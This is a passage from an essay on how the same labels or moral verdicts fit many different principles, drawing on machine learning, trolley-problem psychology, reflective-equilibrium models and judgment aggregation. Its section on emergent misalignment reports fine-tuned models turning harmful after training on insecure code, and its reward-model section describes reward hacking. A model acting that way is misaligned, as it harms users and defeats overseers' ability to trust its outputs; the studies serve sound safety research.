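Findeis and colleagues tested each list by giving it to a language model and asking the model to predict people's choices. In one experiment, they built each list from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. The labels were general preferences, which GPT-4o predicted about as well without a list as with one, so the researchers reversed every label to see whether the lists carried any information. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. When they used 324 pairs to build each list and 324 to test it, the figures were 34% and 61%.

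Findeis and colleagues say that quite different constitutions may reproduce the same choices equally well, and they cite Breiman's Rashomon effect. They therefore warn that a principle that fits people's choices may not be the one people used. For instance, the principle of preferring an "overly lengthy" response matched between 52% and 58% of the choices it applied to in three data sets. Presumably few people want an answer to be too long, but they may want a thorough one, and thorough answers tend to be longer.

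They present this as a limitation of their method but don't measure its size. They report accuracies averaged over six seeds, which can't show how often two equally accurate lists disagree about the same pair.

Different models can also make different choices from the same list. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance when using lists that GPT-4o had written for the reversed preferences. Like "forbid if means", a written list has to be interpreted before it can be applied.

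### Narrow and general lessons from the same data

In the next group of experiments, the training labels are computer code but the new cases have moral content. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, recount how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on code with security flaws. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people when answering questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

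Because every training example was a programming task, the data fit at least two lessons: a narrow one, to write insecure code, and a general one, to be harmful whatever the task.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about going after the person with a gun.

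GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the twelve open models did so with both random seeds. Three more showed a significant effect with only one seed. In Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, the insecure version scored 0.99 points worse than the secure one on a ten-point scale with the first seed and 2.06 points worse with the second. Only the second difference was statistically significant. Two seeds are too few to show how much the seed matters, but misalignment is clearly not inevitable.

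Versions saved during training match underspecification more closely. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, and its behaviour on unrelated prompts was not yet significantly worse than the secure version's. That behaviour deteriorated sharply afterwards. With the other seed, the model had learned the whole task by step 8, also without significant misalignment. A developer who looked only at the coding score could hardly have told the early version from the final one.

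Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with other narrow data, such as risky financial advice. Soligo and colleagues then compared a narrow solution with a general one and found the general one much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability, according to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026).

This preference for the general lesson is an inductive bias. A plausible explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of harmful behaviour, so a small adjustment can make it harmful everywhere. The general lesson may therefore be simpler for the model than the narrow one, which also requires a condition for when to be harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have produced the effect by training only a tiny set of added weights, which is consistent with this explanation.

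Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to avoid the general solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Among runs that fitted the data equally well, none behaved much better than the others elsewhere. The researchers can't tell whether the runs all found the same solution or different solutions with the same fault. As with the CoinRun agents, varying the training may not expose a shared bias.

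The bias seems to depend on what the model learned earlier. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) changed the pretraining data in an artificial setting. A larger share of faulty examples in pretraining made a fault learned on one hard task spread more widely, but made little difference for an easy task.

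Researchers still disagree about how to interpret emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for explaining it as ordinary generalisation from the training data and the base model, which fits the inductive-bias account. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a more serious problem. It reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but largely because the good and bad responses differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. The effect may therefore depend on superficial features of the data as well as on a general preference for broad lessons.

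### Moral verdicts as labels

The best-known data set for a direct test is ETHICS, from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Its five parts cover commonsense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Labels in the commonsense part record whether an action is morally wrong, which is close to a verdict in the sense used for the trolley cases. ETHICS has an ordinary test set and a Hard Test set, which was filtered for examples that are difficult for models. The paper's fine-tuned models did substantially worse on the Hard Test set.

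No published study seems to have fine-tuned many copies of a model on ETHICS, changing only the seed, and measured how often equally accurate copies disagree on the Hard Test. The closest is *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), which reports repeated runs on the commonsense part of ETHICS. These experiments also fine-tuned models on brain scans, and accuracy varied widely between runs. In one group of seven RoBERTa-large runs, the average score on the ordinary test was 66.1%, with a standard deviation of 20.3 points, and the best run scored 91.4%. These averages don't measure whether two accurate copies gave the same verdicts.

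*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared the verdicts of four companies' models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3) on 2,939 everyday moral dilemmas. Pairs of models agreed between 63.4% and 77.3% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be random, because the models, especially DeepSeek, did not always repeat their verdict on the same dilemma.

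*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five leading models and found that they agreed on most scenarios. On the rest, their agreement was close to chance (0.08 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement). The score is low partly because the researchers classed scenarios as disputed based on the models' own disagreement. But moral philosophers also dispute most of these scenarios. Letting the models reason before answering seemed to reduce disagreement on the disputed scenarios, but it created new disagreement on about 5% of the scenarios they had previously agreed on.

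Both studies used moral verdicts, but their models differed in training data as well as design. The models could have disagreed because they learned different verdicts, so their disagreements don't show that the same verdicts support different principles.

The missing experiment would not need much compute with small models. Someone could repeat McCoy and colleagues' BERT experiment with the commonsense part of ETHICS, using several pretraining seeds and many fine-tuning seeds. They would keep only the copies with nearly equal scores on the ordinary test and record how each one classifies every case in the Hard Test.

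As with the ObjectNet photographs, lower accuracy alone would produce some extra disagreement on the Hard Test. Suppose every copy is right 90% of the time on the ordinary test and 70% on the Hard Test, and the copies' errors are independent. Two copies would then disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the ordinary cases and 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the hard ones. That rise would not show that the copies had learned different principles. A pattern in the disagreements would be better evidence, such as if one group of copies consistently labeled harm used as a means wrong and another labeled physical force wrong.

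ETHICS wasn't designed to reveal such a pattern. A second version of the experiment could train the copies on cases in which means and force always occur together, then test them on trap doors and collisions. Each copy's verdicts would show which of the four trolley rules it had come closest to learning. If the copies learned different rules, the seed would be determining the principle. If they all learned the same rule, the experimenter could repeat the training from a different base model to see whether the rule depended on pretraining.

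If the models can explain themselves, the experimenter could also compare their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) does this for people and language models on items adapted from ETHICS, measuring agreement on the verdict separately from agreement on the moral grounds. Applying the method to copies trained on the same verdicts would test whether those that agree on a verdict also give the same reasons.

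## Do people and formal models of moral reasoning reach different principles from the same verdicts?

To study whether moral reasoning would settle on the same principle if repeated, researchers can run a simplified computer model of it as often as needed, and psychologists can show the same cases to different people in different orders. They can't repeat a philosopher's upbringing to see whether she would reach the same principle again.

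### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

Reflective equilibrium is a state in which verdicts and principles cohere. Philosophers usually describe the search for it only loosely, but in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned it into a procedure that a computer can follow.

Their model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about a topic. For trolley cases, the pool might include the verdict that pushing the man is impermissible and the principle that we must always save the most lives, along with the negation of each. Some sentences imply others. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles. The theory must be consistent, but the commitments may contradict each other in ways she hasn't noticed.

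Three scores measure how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

account = 1 − (D/N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/m)²

faithfulness = 1 − (L/N)²

N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. D rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the person has no view. Systematicity is higher when a theory has few principles (p) and many implications (m, which includes the principles). Faithfulness falls as L, the number of initial commitments the person has reversed or dropped, rises. The overall score is a weighted average of these three measures. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues give account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10.

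The person begins with her initial commitments and an arbitrary theory. She replaces the theory with the one that scores best given her commitments, then replaces her commitments with those that score best given the new theory. If several options tie for best and she doesn't already hold one of them, she picks one at random. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. The process always ends, because every change raises the overall score and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

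### One starting point, two principles

One example in the paper has seven sentences, which we can treat as two principles, P and Q, and five verdicts, a to e. P implies a, b and c but contradicts d. Q implies c, d and e but contradicts b. The person starts by accepting all five verdicts and neither principle.

Two theories tie for best at the first step. One consists of Q with verdict a added as a second principle, and the other consists of P with e added. Suppose she picks the first. She reverses her verdict on b, because Q contradicts it. She then removes a from her theory, since one principle is more systematic than two, and gives up a as a verdict because the theory no longer supports it. She ends up with Q and the verdicts c, d and e. If she had picked the other theory, she would have ended up with P and the verdicts a, b and c.

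Both end points have perfect scores for account and systematicity. Each gives up two of the original verdicts, so faithfulness is 1 − (2/7)² = 0.918 and the overall score is 0.992. The random choice at the first step works like a random seed because it determines which principle the person adopts. Unlike a machine-learning model, she also changes the data, so each principle fits only the verdicts she keeps after adopting it.

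She could keep all five verdicts by making each one a separate principle, but that scores only about 0.82. Much of this is due to the weights. When they are 0.45 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.20 for faithfulness, the best end points keep four verdicts and have two principles. The weights therefore act as an inductive bias, and Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself, the topic or the individual should determine them.

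Different initial commitments can also lead to the same result. In the paper's other three examples, the person starts with a different set of commitments each time, including one contradictory set, and always reaches P.

Later simulations ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two random sets of initial commitments for each. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to a full equilibrium, which has the best possible overall score and a theory that implies all of the commitments and nothing else. Of these starting points, 77% led to only one full equilibrium, and the rest could lead to several, depending on the random choices. When both starting points for the same set of arguments led to only one full equilibrium, they led to the same one in 27% of cases.

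The process did reduce disagreement. Only 7% of the paired starting points could be held together without contradiction, compared with 31% of the paired end points. But these percentages may not carry over to ethics, where the arguments aren't random. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions of the model and found that its behaviour depends crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences.

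### Meeting the cases one at a time

In this model, the person sees the whole pool of sentences from the start. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) instead simulates groups of ten agents who encounter cases one by one, much as philosophers do when somebody thinks of a new example.

Each case is a list of yes/no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, and it covers every case similar enough to the central one. For example, a principle with the central case YYYY and a tolerance of 0.25 covers YYYY and the four cases that differ from it in one feature. With five features, there are 128 nontrivial principles of this kind, compared with about 4.3 billion possible rules overall.

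The agents have intuitions about some of the cases. When an intuition conflicts with an agent's principle, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, choose a new central case or change the tolerance. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the process so that every agent reaches an equilibrium.

Agents who started with different principles usually ended with nearly ten different ones. Even agents who started with the same principle and the same intuitions often diverged, because they resolved conflicts in different ways. They diverged more when they considered the cases in different orders. Agents did well at reaching a shared principle only when they also considered the cases in the same order, agreed on which features mattered most and consistently favoured the same way of resolving conflicts.

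The agents diverged more when they had more intuitions, whereas in the earlier counts every new verdict halved the number of rules that fit. This is probably because Baumgaertner and Lassiter assigned most of the intuitions at random. If half of the 32 cases have random intuitions, the chance that any of the 128 principles fits them all is at most 0.2%. Each extra intuition therefore tends to create another conflict, which agents can resolve in different ways. The linear classifiers in Marx and colleagues' artificial example disagreed for a similar reason.

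Baumgaertner and Lassiter also gave the agents intuitions that followed a pattern, in which one feature was necessary for accepting a case. This helped the agents agree, but only when they had few intuitions. Part of the reason may be that a principle with a central case and a tolerance can't depend on one feature alone.

These agents never share information or reconsider a case after classifying it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who did share information would converge much more reliably. Real philosophers read each other's papers and teach each other's students, so the simulations probably overstate how far people would diverge for this reason.

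### The order of trolley cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. People who first see the case of pushing someone in front of a trolley usually condemn the push and then tend to judge switching the trolley to another track just as harshly, while those who see the switch first are more likely to approve of it and still condemn the push.

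In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012), philosophers considered the cases and then said whether they endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. The doctrine is close to "forbid if means". Of the philosophers who saw the switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who saw the push first.

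Participants also judged pairs of cases about moral luck, such as two drunk drivers of whom only one kills someone. When the order of both the trolley and moral luck cases encouraged philosophers to judge the cases in each pair differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine. When both orders encouraged them to judge the cases alike, 28% did. Among those with a doctorate in philosophy and some expertise in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that many philosophers judge the cases first, influenced by things like order, and then choose a principle that justifies their judgments.

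The order of cases is arbitrary, like a random seed, and seems to have affected which principle people adopted. It also changed their verdicts, whereas a new seed leaves the labels unchanged. A philosopher who condemns only the push sees a moral difference that the doctrine could explain, while one who judges the switch and the push equally bad does not. Because their verdicts differ, their different principles are not evidence that the same verdicts can support both. A better test would compare only philosophers who gave the same verdicts and check whether order still predicted their principles.

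The moral luck cases come closer to this, since they involve drunk drivers rather than trolleys. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention that the order of those cases also affected philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine in the first study, which they had not predicted. This might mean that judging one pair of cases alike encourages people to judge other pairs alike.

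That second paper describes a larger experiment, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the switch case and either the push case or a trap-door case, rating each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

| Result | Switch first | Push or trap door first |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the switch, all participants | 3.2 | 4.2 |
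| Rated the switch and the push the same | 24% | 45% |
| Rated the switch and the trap door the same | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophers who endorsed double effect | 59% | 62% |
| Other participants who endorsed double effect | 51% | 58% |

Order again changed the verdicts, and philosophers were about as susceptible as everyone else. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the effect was reduced by familiarity with trolley problems, self-reported expertise, a previously stable opinion, or an instruction to think carefully combined with a compulsory 15-second delay. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% of those who saw the switch case first rated the two cases the same, compared with 56% of those who saw it second.

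The effect on principles did not replicate. The difference between 59% and 62% could easily be due to chance, and it is in the opposite direction from the first study. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention several changes that might have mattered, including dropping the moral luck cases and telling half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who did not already know of such research took the version most like the original, too few for a useful comparison. So there is good evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts, but only mixed evidence that it affects their principles.

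The choice of cases had a clearer effect. Both the push and the trap door use the victim's death as a means, so they are alike under the doctrine of double effect. Yet 60% of the non-philosophers who had seen the push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had seen the trap door. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had predicted this. People judge the push more harshly because it is physical, so it seems more different from the switch, and the doctrine is a convenient way to explain that difference. A person can therefore react to the force and then adopt a principle about means. Among philosophers the gap was smaller, 63% to 57%, and could be due to chance.

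The order in which people meet cases might also influence a whole field. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Mike Otsuka quotes his own suggestion from 2008 that philosophers may approve of turning the trolley in loop cases because they first met such a case alongside the ordinary switch. He had shown students a case like the footbridge and then a new kind of loop case, before they had seen the switch. Most of those who gave an opinion said turning the trolley was impermissible. Schwitzgebel replies that he and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend.

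### Verdicts that change from day to day

People can also give different answers to the same moral question at different times. In a study in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people made the same comparisons about who should receive a kidney in several sessions, and some of their answers changed between sessions. The researchers warn that AI tools built to model people's moral preferences could therefore make decisions that conflict with those people's values.

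Unstable verdicts are a reason not to require a principle to fit all of them. Suppose a person has a settled view about each of twelve cases but gives the opposite answer one time in ten, independently for each case and session. Her answers to a given case will then differ between two sessions 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. All twelve answers in a session have a 0.9¹², or 28%, chance of matching her settled views. If she accepts only principles that fit all twelve answers, she has a 72% chance of rejecting a principle that fits her settled views.

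| Mismatches allowed | Chance of keeping the principle that fits her settled views | Rules in the set (five features) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | about 1 million |
| 1 | 66% | about 14 million |
| 2 | 89% | about 83 million |

A higher tolerance makes her less likely to reject the right principle, but it also admits many more rival principles, as it does with noisy labels in machine learning. She could instead answer each question in three sessions and use the majority answer. Each majority answer would be wrong 2.8% of the time, and requiring an exact fit to these answers would keep the right principle 71% of the time without admitting more rivals.

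Repetition only helps with errors that vary from session to session. If she always considers the push before the switch, she may make the same mistake every time. A group's majority verdict can also be stable when individuals' answers aren't, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The kidney study measured the stability of each participant's answers, not of the group's.

### How people might learn the same rule

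The philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues argue, however, that people can learn specific moral rules from a few examples by Bayesian reasoning, which raises the probability of rules that make the observed examples more likely. If they are right, a sensible learner would find some of the rules that fit the examples more credible than others.

Their argument relies on the size principle. Suppose somebody learns a rule from examples of acts it forbids, sampled at random from all the cases it forbids. If the rule forbids a given number of cases (its size), the probability of any particular series of n examples is

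(1/size)ⁿ.

A rule that forbids fewer cases therefore gains on a broader one with every example that fits both.

The four trolley rules show how quickly this works. Suppose a learner initially considers them equally probable and then hears only examples of forbidden pushes.

| Rule | Cases forbidden | Likelihood of three pushes | Probability after one push | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
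| Forbid if both | 1 | 1 | 43% | 78% | 94% |
| Forbid if means | 2 | 1/8 | 21% | 10% | 3% |
| Forbid if force | 2 | 1/8 | 21% | 10% | 3% |
| Forbid if either | 3 | 1/27 | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |

All four rules still fit every example. But if the rule were "forbid if means", about half of the examples should have been trap-door cases, so their absence is evidence for the narrower rule. The best-supported rule, "forbid if both", also best fits the ratings in Greene and colleagues' four-way experiment, although that experiment didn't examine how people had learned it.

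Learners with different initial opinions can reach the same rule in this way. Suppose one person thinks "forbid if both" and "forbid if means" are equally likely, while another thinks "forbid if means" is ten times as likely. Each push doubles the odds in favour of "forbid if both". After ten pushes, the first person's odds are 1,024 to 1 and the second's are about 102 to 1, so both are nearly certain of "forbid if both".

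They agree because they share an assumption about how the examples were chosen. If they had assumed that someone picked the cases without regard to the rule and then labelled them, all four rules would predict the label on a push equally well, and seeing more pushes would not change the odds. The shared assumption is an inductive bias. If most people have it, their principles could differ much less than we would expect from the number of rules that fit.

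A shared bias can also make everyone wrong. The calculation treats a trap-door case as just as likely to come up as a push, but trap doors are rare. Suppose that for every 49 pushes there is one trap-door case and one collision. Under "forbid if means", 49 of every 50 forbidden acts would then be pushes, so hearing only about pushes is hardly evidence against it. After five pushes, a learner who accounted for these frequencies would give "forbid if both" a probability of 28%, "forbid if means" and "forbid if force" 25% each, and "forbid if either" 23%. A community that overlooked how rare trap doors are would be 94% confident in "forbid if both", even if the correct rule was "forbid if means".

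The size principle is also less useful for the cases philosophers discuss, because cases invented to distinguish two principles are not a random sample of the acts that any rule forbids.

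## Does taking a vote among rival principles help?

An engineer with several equally accurate models can run them all on a new input and combine their answers instead of choosing one model. The group is then called an ensemble. A philosopher whose verdicts fit several principles could likewise put each new case to a vote among those principles.

### Averaging and abstaining

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks on the same data, each with a different random seed, and averaged their predicted probabilities. On the ImageNet photographs, a single network's top prediction was wrong 22.2% of the time. Averaging five networks reduced this to 19.1%, and averaging ten reduced it to 18.7%.

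An ensemble can also help identify unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, so every available answer was wrong. The more networks they averaged, the less confident the combined prediction became. However, the networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

An average always gives an answer, even when the models are split. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proposes an ensemble that can abstain. Each model votes, and the engineer calculates how probable a split at least this lopsided would be if the two leading answers were equally popular among all the models the training procedure could produce. If the probability is above 5%, the ensemble gives no answer.

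Black and colleagues tried this on seven data sets, mostly about credit and medicine. Among single models that differed only in their random seed, at least two gave different predictions on 3.7% to 57% of the test cases, depending on the data set. The selective ensembles never gave conflicting predictions, but they abstained on some cases.

| Models voting | Narrowest split that passes | Abstentions, six data sets | Abstentions, German credit data |
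|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9–1 | 2.6–5.9% | 29.1% |
| 15 | 12–3 | 1.8–4.2% | 20.5% |
| 20 | 15–5 | 1.4–3.6% | 16.5% |

A group of five models always abstains because even a 5–0 vote would occur 6.25% of the time, or 2 × (1/2)⁵, if the two answers were equally popular. With 20 models, accuracy was less than two points below that of an ordinary vote on six of the data sets when every abstention was counted as a mistake. On the German credit data, which had only 800 examples, the gap was about eight points.

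Black and colleagues also proved that, when the ensemble does answer, it has at most a 5% chance of contradicting the answer that most models from the same training procedure would give. That answer may still be wrong. For example, all the agents in a CoinRun ensemble would have voted to run past the coin.

### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models are a harder test, because the language model they score learns to exploit their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models, singly and in groups of five, to pick the best of several summaries. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the original language model. It rated the chosen summary better 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had picked it, 87.3% when five models with the same pretraining seed had, and 90% when the five had different pretraining seeds.

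Groups with different pretraining seeds also did best in reinforcement learning. The larger model's scores still fell with too much training, but only when the group was made up of the smallest reward models.

Some faults remained because every member of the ensemble had them. In the human-rated data, about 8% of an assistant's replies were lists, both among the replies people preferred and among the others. After training with the ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that its members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training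 data.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were more optimistic. They tried two cautious ways of combining scores, both of which mark a response down when the reward models disagree about it. When the ensemble only had to pick the best of many responses, quality didn't decline with either method, but it did with a plain average if a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model to avoid a decline. These results may differ from Eisenstein and colleagues' partly because Coste and colleagues used artificial preference labels instead of human ones.

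A standard formula shows why both groups saw an improvement and why it has a limit. Suppose that each model's error averages zero and has variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The average of M models then has an expected squared error of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and averaging five models reduces the squared error to 20% of a single model's. If ρ is 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 60%, and no number of models can bring it below 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when a reward model's scores are close to the true ones on average, improvements in its scores carry over to true quality. The paper uses this result to explain why averaging helps.

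More varied members don't always solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different developers judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and their average judgment served as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that choosing different seeds or models does not guarantee that members will make different errors on the outputs training eventually produces. The need to save computation also encourages engineers to use similar members. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that require less computation, some of which attach several scoring layers to one shared network.

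### A vote on the trap door

If the four trolley rules vote on the trap door or the collision, the result is a 2–2 tie.

A philosopher could break the tie by deciding that one of the rules isn't a serious candidate. The vote among the remaining three is then 2–1 in both cases, but each rule she might remove leads to a different pair of verdicts.

| Rule removed | Trap door | Collision | The vote matches |
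|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid if either | permit | permit | Forbid if both |
| Forbid if both | forbid | forbid | Forbid if either |
| Forbid if force | forbid | permit | Forbid if means |
| Forbid if means | permit | forbid | Forbid if force |

Any of the four rules can win if she leaves out the rule that disagrees with it on both open cases. She could also change the result by splitting a rule in two. If only "forbid if means" and "forbid if force" are on the list, they tie. If she then splits the force rule into one about pushing with bare hands and another about pushing with hands or a pole, both forbid the collision and permit the trap door, so force wins.

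Admitting every rule that fits doesn't help either, because those rules always divide evenly on an unjudged case.

Engineers avoid this problem because they don't choose the voting models one by one. They run the same training procedure with different random seeds, and an answer gets more votes if the procedure tends to produce it. The vote therefore measures the procedure's inductive bias, which may be a good one. No comparable procedure produces moral principles, and a list of rules that a philosopher finds plausible isn't a random sample of anything. The test that Black and colleagues use would therefore be meaningless here, even with a unanimous vote.

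### A rule that no member holds

Suppose three philosophers each think a different single feature makes the push wrong: using the death as a means, using personal force, or being physically close to the victim. The switch has none of these features and the push has all three, so each rule fits both verdicts. A majority vote among them forbids an act if it has at least two of the features, a rule none of them accepts.

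This majority rule permits opening a trap door by remote control, since only the first philosopher objects. It forbids opening the same trap door with a lever beside the victim, because the third philosopher now objects too. The majority has no good explanation for why the lever's position matters, since the first philosopher thinks distance is irrelevant and the third thinks it is all that matters.

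The majority rule may still give better verdicts than picking one of the three rules at random. Three yes/no features make eight kinds of case. Suppose these are equally common and one of the three rules is correct. A random pick is correct a third of the time and otherwise gets four of the eight cases wrong, so its average error is 33%. The majority rule always gets two cases wrong, an error of 25%, so the philosophers should expect fewer wrong verdicts if they vote, even though they are then certain to follow a mistaken principle.

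Engineers have good reason to combine models. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that an ensemble can be more powerful than any of its members, which is useful if the right model isn't among them. But a moral principle should also explain its verdicts, and a majority vote among rival principles doesn't explain why a verdict is right.

List and Pettit (2002) show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that this kind of difficulty is general. In their first example, a court of three judges should find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it. Two judges think the contract was valid, and two think he breached it, but only one thinks both. A majority therefore accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

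The three philosophers are in the same position. If they vote on whether using a death as a means makes an act wrong, they decide 2–1 that it doesn't. They reject personal force and closeness by the same margin each. Yet they unanimously forbid the push, and they all agree that one of these three features makes it wrong.

List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure can avoid such results if it meets three modest conditions: it accepts any combination of individually rational opinions, treats all members alike and treats all propositions alike. Such a procedure cannot guarantee collective judgments that are at once consistent, include everything they imply and take a position on every question.

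A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. It could vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows, but here that would permit the push, which all three philosophers condemn. If it votes only on cases, it gets the two-feature rule. List and Pettit point out that nothing marks some propositions as the premises, since what one person treats as a premise another treats as a conclusion.

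The group could also accept a proposition only if a large majority supports it. With k propositions, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes guarantees consistency. The philosophers are voting on four propositions, the three features and the push, so each would need more than three quarters of the votes, which in a group of three means all of them. They would forbid the push and take no position on why it is wrong. This rule resembles a selective ensemble and has a similar drawback, since a group that needs near-unanimity can rarely decide anything.

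Voting causes no inconsistency if the members can line up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. An odd-numbered group then always adopts the opinions of the person in the middle. This is why each vote in the table above produced one of the original rules. For instance, "forbid if both", "forbid if means" and "forbid if either" run from the most lenient to the strictest, so the vote produces "forbid if means". The three single-feature philosophers can't form such a line, because each is outvoted by the other two on some case and so none of them can be in the middle.

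### Weighing principles instead of counting them

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what a person should do when she isn't sure which moral theory is right. They usually give each theory a credence, which is the probability she assigns to its being true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend combining credences with choiceworthiness, the strength of a theory's reasons for an option. Where the numbers exist, she should choose the option A with the highest value of

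Σᵢ pᵢ × CWᵢ(A),

where pᵢ is her credence in theory i and CWᵢ(A) is how choiceworthy A is according to that theory.

This method can break the tie over the trap door. Suppose she gives each of the four rules a credence of 25% and scores doing nothing as 0. Dropping the man scores +4 under the two rules that permit it, for a net gain of four lives, and −w under the two that forbid it. The expected choiceworthiness of dropping him is then 2 − w/2, so she should drop him if w is below 4 and leave him alone if it is above. But she can't get w from the rules that forbid dropping him, because they don't specify how much worse it is than letting four more people die. MacAskill and colleagues defend other methods for theories that lack such numbers.

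Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare several methods with the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that adds the welfare of pigs but not clams, 10% to one that includes all animals, and 20% to an absolute ban on pork. If she follows her favourite theory, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams, which she gives a 50% chance of being permissible. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would plausibly lead her to the lentil curry, since the stakes are much higher under the theories that count against the other dishes.

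Picking the option most likely to be permissible is the same as taking a vote weighted by credence, so the stakes don't affect the result, just as they didn't in the trolley votes. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness can give the stakes too much weight. A theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could dominate someone's decisions even if she thought it very improbable.

Newberry and Ord's own proposal is an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery would decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to compromise with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would probably also choose the curry.

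Bargaining could overturn the simple trolley votes. In a parliament divided equally among "forbid if means", "forbid if force" and "forbid if both", a separate vote on each case permits both the trap door and the collision. But the delegates for means could offer to vote against the collision if the delegates for force vote against the trap door. If each side cares more about the killing it condemns than about the rescue it would give up, both gain from the deal, and the parliament forbids both acts. Other deals are possible, and the outcome depends on the bargaining rules, which Newberry and Ord admit they haven't fully specified. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) analyse such bargaining in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

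The parliament avoids comparing stakes across theories, but it still needs credences. The verdicts on the switch and the push don't supply them, because all four trolley rules fit those verdicts equally well. MacAskill and colleagues say that their book doesn't discuss what credences people should have in moral theories, except to argue for a reasonable degree of uncertainty.

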